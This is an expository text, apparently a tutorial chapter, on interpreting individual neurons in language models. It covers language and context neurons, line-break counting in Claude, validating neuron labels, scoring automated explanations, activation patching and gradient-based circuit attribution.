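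Neurons that are mostly active in one language can still matter for another. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating neurons specific to C++ lowered performance on writing Java by 35.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 23.6% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The two languages' similar syntax may explain this. It is harder to explain why ablating Python neurons reduced Llama's JavaScript performance by 77.6% but had a negligible effect on Qwen's. *CRANE* (2026) avoids the problem by counting a set of neurons as specific to a language only if intervening on them harms that language more than others, regardless of when they are active.

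### A German neuron and the sequences that depend on it

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, measured how much a German neuron in layer 3 of Pythia 70M affects predictions directly and how much through later layers. They ablated it by fixing its activation at its average on English text, which raised the loss on German text by over 10%.

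To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally and stored the outputs of the later layers. They then ablated the neuron and ran the model again with those stored outputs in place, so any change in the predictions had to come directly from the neuron. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and used later-layer outputs from a run in which it was ablated.

The neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. It directly raises the scores of common German tokens and leaves those of common English tokens almost unchanged. It also has an indirect effect through later layers, which complete German n-grams only when the neuron is active. This could be useful for a word such as "die", which is an article in German and a verb in English, and is followed by different words in each language.

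Quirke and colleagues studied this indirect effect with 189 three-token German sequences. To confirm that the model was responding to the sequence itself, they placed candidate sequences after 20 randomly chosen common German tokens. In the fully trained model, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences. They had selected sequences that depended strongly on the neuron, so the figure doesn't apply to German n-grams in general. They attribute the completions to later-layer neurons but note that individual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons, so only the German-detecting part of the mechanism has been traced to a single neuron.

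Around the tenth saved checkpoint, the model's predictions improved rapidly on both German and English text. The model learned to complete the German sequences, and the German neuron began to distinguish the two languages, but the completions did not yet depend on the neuron. At checkpoint 20, ablating the neuron raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, and the increase did not pass 10% until checkpoint 100. The selected sequences also came to depend on the neuron gradually, starting at about checkpoint 30.

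Connecting the two parts hardly improved the model's predictions for these sequences, so it is unclear why training connected them. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection reduces interference. If the model stores many n-grams in superposition, unrelated English text could partly activate a German one, and requiring the German neuron to be active would prevent this. The sudden early improvement may also have a mundane explanation, since it happened while the training procedure was still increasing the size of its updates.

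At some point in training, 229 neurons could distinguish German from English with an $F_1$ of at least 0.85. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, and ablating most of them did not noticeably change the loss. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a neuron. The probes compared German only with English, so some of the 229 neurons may have responded to any language other than English. This is less likely for the main German neuron, because the tokens it promotes are German.

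### Finding context neurons from the weights

Probes and activation statistics can find a neuron only if something in the sample text activates it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) instead uses the weights of GPT-2 Small's first layer and a single "calibration text".

The method relies on how attention works. An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own weights. At every position, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far and adds up information from them in proportion. For a fixed current token and position, Gibson approximates the share of attention that goes to token $x_i$ as

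$$a_i = \frac{p_i\, c(x_i)}{\sum_m p_m\, c(x_m)},$$

where $p_i$ depends only on the token's position and $c(x_i)$ mainly on which token it is. Both come from the weights. Only the denominator depends on the whole text, and it would normally make it impossible to say in advance how much a given word will contribute.

However, the denominator barely changes for heads that spread their attention widely, because it is an average over hundreds of tokens. If the tokens were independent, its standard deviation would be that of $c$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$. With attention spread evenly over 500 positions, this factor is $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 4.5%. Gibson therefore measures the denominator once, on the calibration text, and treats it as constant.

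Six of the first layer's 12 heads are suitable. With their denominators fixed, every word in the vocabulary contributes a roughly constant amount $C_j(x)$ to the input of neuron $j$, so the heads' total contribution is

$$\sum_i p_i\, C_j(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is now a typical position weight for the six heads. Sorting the vocabulary by $C_j$ shows which surrounding words push a neuron's input up and which push it down. The words that raise the input of neuron 704 most include "favour", "centre", "London" and the pound sign, while those that lower it most include "favor", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron apparently distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It was inactive on the calibration text, so activations on that text alone would not have revealed it.

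Gibson found hundreds of such neurons, including ones for astronomy, religion and computer code. The formula weights words by distance but otherwise ignores their order when adding them up, so these heads can give a neuron information about which vocabulary a passage uses but not about what the passage says. An article about London in American spelling would push neuron 704's activation both up and down. If a model's answers changed between "colour" and "color", a neuron of this kind would be an obvious possible cause.

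On 1,000 web texts, the approximate and actual contributions of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95. The approximation is worse for texts with an unusual share of very common words such as "the" and "of". For example, it underestimates how strongly the Bible drives the religion neuron. For code, Gibson suggests using a program as the calibration text. More seriously, the method covers only the first layer and doesn't handle rotary position encoding, which most current models use.

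### How a model decides where to break a line

Language and document type are categories, but layout can also involve quantities. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict the line breaks in such a text, a model needs the maximum width, the number of characters already on the current line and the length of the next word. It has to infer all three, because the input doesn't include the lengths of tokens.

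*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. The explanation uses attention heads, small subspaces of the residual stream, and features from a crosscoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once), rather than individual neurons. Someone who looked only at individual neurons might therefore miss the mechanism.

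In one example, the lines of a passage are at most 50 characters long. The current line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would add ten, counting its space and full stop. The word doesn't fit, and the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

Attention heads in the first two layers count the characters since the last line break. For the first few tokens after a break, a head attends mostly to the break, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention on the break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have followed it. The head converts this into characters using the average token length, about four characters, and adjusts for longer or shorter tokens. Different heads cover different parts of the line. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and 11 heads across both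 layers reach 0.97.

The model represents the resulting count as a position on a twisting curve rather than as a single number that grows along the line. The residual vectors for counts from 1 to 150, averaged over many texts, trace this curve, which lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Ten crosscoder features cover overlapping stretches of it. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and the next at about 45 to 65. When the researchers deleted the six-dimensional subspace, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" example, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

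The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the line width, which the model represents in a similar way at each line break. A simplified version puts both numbers on a circle, with the count $n$ at angle $n\delta$ and the width $w$ at angle $w\delta$. A head that rotates the count by $\varepsilon\delta$ before taking the dot product gives the earlier line break an attention score of

$$\cos\big(\delta\,(w - n - \varepsilon)\big),$$

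which is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would simply grow with the count and have no such peak.

One head is not enough to determine how many characters are left. In the simplified version, a head with $\varepsilon = 11$ gives the same score with 5 characters left as with 17. One of Claude's heads also separates these two numbers poorly, and the model resolves the ambiguity by combining several heads with different offsets.

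In later layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If one direction represents the remaining space $r$ and another the word length $\ell$, a single linear boundary separates the cases where $\ell > r$ from those where the word fits. The researchers derived such a boundary from average activations, and on real text it ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time. Some crosscoder features are active only when the predicted word is too long for the line, and these raise the probability of a break.

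Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for the row and column of a table, and Llama-3.1-8B also represents the character count as a helix-like curve. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama to bring this curve closer to an ideal shape, without training it on line breaks. Its average error in placing a break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. This supports the idea that the curve matters, but the curve may not fully explain the improvement. In a parallel experiment on adding months, copying the improved representation into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, so the training had evidently changed other things as well.

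Knowing the mechanism let the Anthropic researchers predict a surface cue that would disrupt it. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in git diffs, a format for listing changes to code, where a line count may sensibly start after the mark. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the line's length drew some of the heads' attention from the previous line break to the mark and disrupted the model's prediction of a new break. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few strings that seriously disrupted this prediction mostly resembled code or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

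## Checking that a neuron responds to what it seems to

A search for neurons usually ends with a label, such as "weather" or "French text". A label can fit every example an investigator has looked at and still be wrong, because the neuron may also respond to things missing from those examples. The label is therefore worth checking on more text before testing whether the neuron affects the model's answers.

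### A neuron for "prime factors"

Gurnee and colleagues also used sparse probes to look for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose meanings differ from those of their separate words. The negative examples shared one word with the term, such as "prime minister" and "risk factors" for "prime factors". For each term, they found many neurons that could each separate it from these examples almost perfectly.

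Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M distinguishes "prime factors" from its parts in this way. But when the researchers ran much more text through the model, the neuron also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, including "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"). Testing near misses had shown that the neuron didn't respond to "prime" or "factors" alone, but it could not show whether the neuron responded to phrases containing neither word.

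The neuron's 20 strongest activations would not have revealed this variety either. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who started from this list might have called it a neuron for a German word, rather than for the mathematical term they would have inferred from the probe.

If each neuron that responds to a term also responds to many others, the model needs another way to identify the term. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that were active on "social security" and mostly inactive on phrases with only one of the two words. All three also responded to unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Yet the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Some invented activations show how this can work:

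| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| social media | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| airport security | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| hot dog | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| red tape | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each neuron activates most strongly on a phrase other than "social security", but that is the only phrase that activates all three. A ReLU neuron in a later layer that summed the three activations with a bias of −6 would activate on "social security" and nothing else in the table.

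Superposition works well here because the text up to any token ends in exactly one two-word phrase. If "prime factors" and "hot dog" could end at the same token, their activations would add up to 9 and the later neuron would respond as it does to "social security". An investigator studying how a model recognises a phrase in its early layers should therefore expect to find a group of neurons, none of which has a simple label.

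### Looking beyond the strongest examples

The first check is to sample from the whole range of a neuron's activations. Bricken and colleagues did this for an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script. When the feature's activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. It matters most that the label fits strong activations, because they usually affect the model's predictions more, but weak ones can be far more common.

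Suppose a neuron activates weakly 9,000 times, moderately 900 times and strongly 100 times. If its label fits 30% of the weak activations, 70% of the moderate ones and all of the strong ones, it fits only 34% overall, even though it fits all of the 20 strongest. An investigator can estimate the overall figure by reading 50 examples from each group and weighting the results by group size. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that a related method, importance sampling, cut the cost of having people check labels by a factor of about 30.

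A sample can miss rare exceptions. If 300 randomly chosen activations all fit the label, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). This is one reason Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning.

Averaging a neuron's activation over every occurrence of each token can also correct a label for what the neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. The averages suggested that most of these neurons respond to anything connected with the sport, while the one for hockey players seems to respond to Canada.

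### Trying a second corpus

A label may also hold only for the kind of text in which an investigator found it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's final layer, then picked one position in the vector and read the ten sentences with the highest values there.

Among sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each list suggests a clear label for the neuron, unrelated to the other two.

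To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for individual "neurons" and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the top-ranked sets for random directions, which combine all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions. Across four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

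Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of sentences lies furthest along a given direction in each corpus.

The study's "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's output, which has no privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that they did no better than random directions. MLP neurons might do better. The advice to use several corpora still applies to both, as we can see from the German words that activate neuron 111.

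In 2023, Makelov and colleagues gave the term "interpretability illusion" a second meaning, using it for misleading results from interventions on subspaces of a model's activations. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition would count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions.

### Precision, recall and a neuron for paper titles

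The next check is to measure precision and recall again on text in which everything appears about as often as it normally does. Gurnee and colleagues show why this matters with a neuron that seemed to respond to the titles of scientific papers. Its $F_1$ score was above 0.95, yet fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

A score this high is possible because headings are rare. Suppose a corpus of 10 million tokens contains 10,000 title tokens and 12,000 section-heading tokens, and the neuron is active on all of these and nothing else. An investigator tests it on the title tokens and an equal number of random other tokens. Only about 12 of the random tokens will be in headings, so precision is 10,000 out of 10,012, and $F_1$ is 0.999. On the whole corpus, precision is 10,000 out of 22,000, or 45%, and $F_1$ falls to 0.63.

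The investigator should then read the passages that activated the neuron but don't fit its label, since low precision alone doesn't show whether a neuron has one broader meaning or several unrelated ones. The title neuron's extra activations were all on headings of some kind, so a broader label, such as "titles and section headings", would probably fit. Neuron 111's extra activations were too unrelated for any sensible broader label to cover. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, as we would expect if each responds to many terms.

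Some less obvious examples involve grammar. One neuron in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B is active on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that describe a noun, as in "the letter written by the bank". Another neuron, in layer 9, is active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, so labelling it with one would be misleading.

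When recall is low, another unit may cover the missing cases. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied was inactive on several occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Removing only the first feature would therefore leave part of the model's response to Arabic intact.

### Checking the output and trying to break the label

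A neuron's output vector gives evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of text. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons that are always active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. According to the dot-product estimate described earlier, these neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones, as the label would suggest.

The neurons most raise the scores of sentence openers such as "Finally" and "However". They lower the scores of proper nouns and chemical symbols, so they do not promote all capitalised tokens. The lowercase tokens they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which often follow a full stop in web addresses. As with token detectors, this check is less reliable in early layers.

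The last check is to write inputs on which the label is likely to fail. For a surface feature, these should separate the form of the text from its meaning, just as in a behavioural test. A neuron labelled "prime factors" could respond to the phrase or to the mathematical idea, and ordinary text rarely distinguishes the two. A few invented sentences do:

| Input | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
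| The prime factors of 12 are 2 and 3. | original | original |
| The only primes that divide 12 are 2 and 3. | changed | kept |
| Cost and speed were the prime factors in her decision. | kept | changed |

A neuron that responds to the phrase should be active on the first and third sentences, and one that responds to the idea should be active on the first and second. To test the title neuron, an investigator could put the words of a title into an ordinary sentence and lay out an ordinary sentence as a title. These inputs test only the alternatives someone has thought of. Nobody checking a neuron for "prime factors" would think to try "Schönheit", so the corpus checks are still needed.

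### Labels written by language models

Checking every neuron by hand is impractical in a model with hundreds of thousands of them, so researchers often use another language model to write and score descriptions of what the neurons respond to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure as three stages: a model writes a description from examples of a unit's activations, a second stage scores the description by how well it predicts activations, and a third combines the scores. Most recent studies apply this procedure to SAE features, but it also works for neurons.

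There are three common ways to score a description:

- In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a model reads the description and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- In detection, a model decides which passages contain something that activates the unit. EleutherAI's system, which uses detection and openly available models, costs about 150 times less than simulation with GPT-4.
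- In fuzzing, a model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

A good score for a neuron's description should fall when the description gets worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring measures by taking a correct label and either removing half of the cases it covers or adding an equal number of random wrong ones. Only five measures reliably gave lower scores after both changes: correlation, cosine similarity, $F_1$, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve.

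Many of the other metrics fail because most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens out of a million, and a label covers those tokens and 1,000 others. The neuron is inactive on half the tokens the label covers, and $F_1$ is 0.67. But the label is right about all of the active tokens and 99.9% of the inactive ones, so balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.9995.

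Correlation also fails if half of the test examples are the neuron's strongest activations and the other half are random, which is a common way to save money. A small random sample will rarely include any of the wrongly covered tokens, so a label that is too broad looks perfect. Similarly, people who see only a neuron's strongest examples cannot tell that "animal" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to pets. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

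Scores also depend heavily on which examples the procedure uses. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature always gets the same score, and values near 0 (estimates can be slightly negative) mean a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. The table gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

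| Scoring method | New random examples | Reworded description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording the description hardly affected simulation and detection but strongly affected fuzzing, which suggests that fuzzing is itself sensitive to surface features. Drawing new examples made all three unreliable. With simulation or detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so a researcher who reported only averages would not notice the problem.

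Reliability would also be low if the features were all about equally easy to describe, because there would be few stable differences between them. In either case, the scores are a poor basis for choosing which neuron to study. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws before relying on the scores.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a shortcut in the scoring tasks. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores fuzzing results for GPT-2 Small. The activating examples in these results are 17-token passages that nearly always have the strongest activation in the middle, so the middle token is usually marked in them but rarely in the other passages. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description, while language models that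 read the description reached 0.838.

The website doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. If the marks in non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. The language models rarely seemed to follow the cue when it pointed to the wrong answer, although there were only 16 such cases per model. So their scores may reflect the descriptions rather than the cue, but a high score on this task can't establish that.

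An easy control is to score a neuron using another neuron's description. On passages cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev achieved a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The gap between the two is much better evidence than the modest 0.331 alone that the descriptions contain information about the features.

### Descriptions of a network that has learned nothing

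An accurate description does not necessarily show that the model learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

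In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

The random models' features were simpler. For each feature, the researchers measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. Most of the activation tended to fall on one or a few tokens in the random models, while in the trained models it was spread more widely, increasingly so in later layers.

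The accuracy of a token-level label, such as "responds to 'weather'", is not evidence that training produced the response. Even random layers probably preserve enough of a token's starting vector for an SAE to recover the token, so the label can be perfectly accurate in an untrained network. An accurate label for a feature that covers many different words, such as a topic, is better evidence, because such features were less common in the random models.

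Heap and colleagues' result is about SAE features, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. An SAE is trained to pick out sparse patterns, whereas a single neuron with random weights is not. A random ReLU neuron would typically be active on around half of all tokens, so it should almost never pass the strict test for token detectors in OPT. An investigator can check this by running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights and counting how many neurons pass.

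## Testing whether a neuron affects the answer

An accurate label describes what activates a neuron, but not whether the model's answers depend on it. Any model has to detect tokens and layout to read. A neuron that detects the reference number in the bank's letters might let the model answer "What is my reference number?", which is harmless. But the same neuron is part of a shortcut if it also makes "declined" more likely for an applicant with strong finances.

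A shortcut exists only if the neuron affects the answer and the answer should not depend on what the neuron detects. A competent reader can judge whether the answer should depend on it, but testing whether the neuron affects the answer requires changing its activation while keeping the input fixed. Many detectors fail this test, including most of the neurons that could distinguish German from English in Pythia 70M.

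### Overwriting an activation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which researchers also used to test the context neurons. Zero ablation replaces a neuron's activation with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with its average activation over a set of texts.

Swapping, which researchers usually call activation patching, takes the new value from a second input. For the bank's letters, it has three steps:

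1. Run the model on a letter that describes strong finances and has no reference number, and store the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on the same letter with a reference number, and record how far the score of "declined" is above or below that of "approved".
3. Run it on the second letter again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with the stored value.

If the score of "declined" falls relative to the score of "approved", the neuron carries some of the cue's effect. The finances are the same in both letters, so they can't explain the change. Replacing the reference number with a neutral line with the same number of tokens, rather than deleting it, keeps every later token in the same position.

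The three interventions can give very different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.5 when the letter has a reference number, 3.5 when it doesn't, and 4 on average. Each unit of activation adds 0.6 to the score of "declined" relative to "approved". For a letter with the number, the results are:

| Intervention | New activation | Change in the score of "declined" relative to "approved" |
|---|---|---|
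| Zero ablation | 0 | −2.7 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | −0.3 |
| Swap | 3.5 | −0.6 |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look 4.5 times as important as the swap does, because most of what it removes is a constant that later layers receive with every letter. Only the swap measures how much the reference number affects the answer through this neuron.

Swapping between two letters that differ only in the reference number reveals the neurons that carry the cue. To find the neurons that carry the reason for the decision, the investigator can use two letters that differ only in the finances. If several neurons do the same job, as in the redundant groups that Shilov and colleagues found, the investigator has to swap them together.

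### Estimating every swap at once

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, each with a separate activation at every token position, so swapping them one at a time would take far too long. Gradient-based attribution estimates the result of every swap from a few runs. If $m$ is the difference between two answers' scores, the simplest estimate for a neuron with activation $v$ is

$$\text{attribution} = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

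where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is its partner, and the gradient $\partial m/\partial v$ is the rate at which $m$ changes with the activation. A single backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, gives this gradient for every neuron. For the neuron in the table, the attribution is $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$, which matches the size of the swap's effect.

The estimate can fail when the effect isn't proportional to the activation. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to $m$ for each unit of activation up to 1, and nothing beyond that. If its activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the partner, swapping in the partner's activation lowers $m$ by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero too.

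Integrated Gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. With ten evenly spaced points, the gradient is 1 at the first three (0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.3. The attribution is $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$, close to the true value. But this takes ten backward passes, and the results can be noisy in deep models.

Arora and colleagues got better results with a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It leaves the model's ordinary computation alone but treats the nonlinear parts as linear when calculating gradients:

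- The factor that normalises the residual stream becomes a constant.
- Each attention head keeps the attention pattern it had on this input.
- The SiLU function, $\phi(t) = t\,\sigma(t)$ with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, becomes $t$ multiplied by a constant, the value of $\sigma(t)$ on this input.
- When a gated neuron multiplies two inputs together, the gradient through each is halved.

The change to SiLU matters most where the function is flat. At its lowest point, $t \approx -1.28$, the true gradient is zero, so the ordinary method would attribute none of the output of −0.28 to the gate's input. RelP uses a slope of $\sigma(-1.28) \approx 0.22$, which attributes all of it to the input, since $-1.28 \times 0.22 \approx -0.28$. The halving prevents double counting. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, each input times its gradient is 6, for a total of 12, twice the actual product.

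Because RelP freezes the attention patterns, it leaves out a neuron's effect on where later layers attend. It would presumably miss this part of the effect of a cue such as the "@@" that misdirected the attention of Claude's line-counting heads. RelP was also not clearly better than a simpler gradient method on a benchmark for attributing behaviour to larger components, such as whole attention heads. Both methods had an average error of 0.08.

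All these estimates depend on the baseline, which is the activation they compare the neuron's activation to. Researchers often use zero when there is no partner input. The neuron in the table then gets an attribution of $4.5 \times 0.6 = 2.7$, which exaggerates its effect just as zero ablation does. Arora and colleagues, working without partner inputs, removed 12 neurons from their results by hand because these were always active and appeared in every task. With a partner input, a neuron whose activation is the same on both inputs gets an attribution of exactly zero.

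### How much of the behaviour a set of neurons explains

Attribution ranks neurons, and the top-ranked ones form a candidate circuit, a small part of the model that is supposed to account for a behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Do we need sparsity afterall* points out that even among random neurons, sorting by gradient would turn up a few with a large effect. The circuit therefore has to be tested on new examples in the unmodified model.

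Two measures are standard. Let $m(M)$ be the average score difference in the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ the difference when every candidate unit is ablated, $m(C)$ the difference when only the circuit is left working, and $m(\bar C)$ the difference when only the circuit is ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

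Suppose the right answer leads by 4.5 in the full model and by 0.5 when everything is ablated. If it leads by 4.1 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. If it leads by 1.3 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is $0.8/4 = 0.2$. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, and a perfect circuit scores 0. Here the circuit alone restores 90% of the lead lost when everything is ablated, but the neurons outside it can restore 20% without it. Completeness matters more for someone who wants to stop a model from using a cue. Both measures average over inputs, so a circuit that is too strong on some inputs and too weak on others can still look faithful.

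Arora and colleagues used these measures to study subject–verb agreement. Their sentences followed four templates, from "The parents" (followed by "are") to longer ones in which other words separate the subject from its verb. For each template, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then kept the top $k$ units, set the others to their average values, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

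The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, even though each layer's MLP has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. A neuron's output vector generally has a non-zero entry in every coordinate, so preserving one neuron's contribution can mean keeping thousands of coordinates, each of which also carries contributions from all the other neurons.

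The attributions fit this explanation. They varied more and reached more extreme values among neurons than among output coordinates, so it took fewer neurons to reach the same total effect. The important neurons were also spread fairly evenly over the layers, whereas the important output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers. Sorting by gradient can't explain the hundredfold difference, since the researchers ranked both kinds of unit the same way.

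With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP eliminated this difference and produced the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier. That count includes a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions. It also excludes the attention heads, which were apparently left intact throughout, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons also did far better than output coordinates and remained competitive with SAE features.

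### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 2025, Anthropic researchers had described the steps Claude takes to answer such questions in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread. They studied a more interpretable replacement model, which they warned "incompletely and imperfectly captures the original". Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

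For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. From these, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then steered each group, which means they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in the way you would expect from the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. On most of the 50 questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron by a factor between 0 and 2 could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

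The single-neuron result is stronger evidence than the group results because it covers many questions and uses a milder intervention. For the groups, the researchers chose neurons by label and then picked a multiplier to suit each group. A multiplier of −4 can also push activations far outside their normal range. The steering results therefore show that these neurons can change the answer, but not how much each one contributes when activations are left unchanged.

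### Surface labels in a causal search

These circuits also include neurons with surface labels. One of the three "say Austin" neurons is labelled for words ending in "un". One of the agreement templates produces phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". A 500-unit circuit for this template includes neurons labelled for a plural suffix, a comma, a full stop and a colon. The comma and full-stop neurons both have sizeable attributions at the word "cars", immediately before the verb.

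These labels don't show that punctuation affects the choice of verb. There is no comma or full stop at "cars", so the labels can't fully describe what the neurons do there. Each neuron also has separate labels for positive and negative activations but only one attribution score, so the comma label might not be the relevant one. The labels come from an automatic system, and Arora and colleagues sometimes reached a different description by reading examples themselves. According to the system, one neuron activates positively on words for qualities or categories, but the researchers concluded that it responds to plural nouns in several languages.

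A neuron that responds to a plural subject is not using a shortcut, since the verb should depend on whether the subject is plural. To look for a shortcut, an investigator would change the other noun. In "The secretary near the cars", the right verb is "has", and it stays "has" if "cars" becomes "car". A neuron that moves the score towards "have" when the noun is "cars" is responding to the wrong word. Arora and colleagues' pairs varied only the subject, so a neuron that responded only to "cars" would have had the same activation in both sentences of a pair and an attribution of zero.

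Labels can be even more misleading in arithmetic. When Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems, one neuron had a 0.999 chance of higher attribution on a random problem whose sum ended in 1 than on a random problem whose sum didn't. But its automatic label is about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, associated with sums ending in 7, has a label about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on US presidents.

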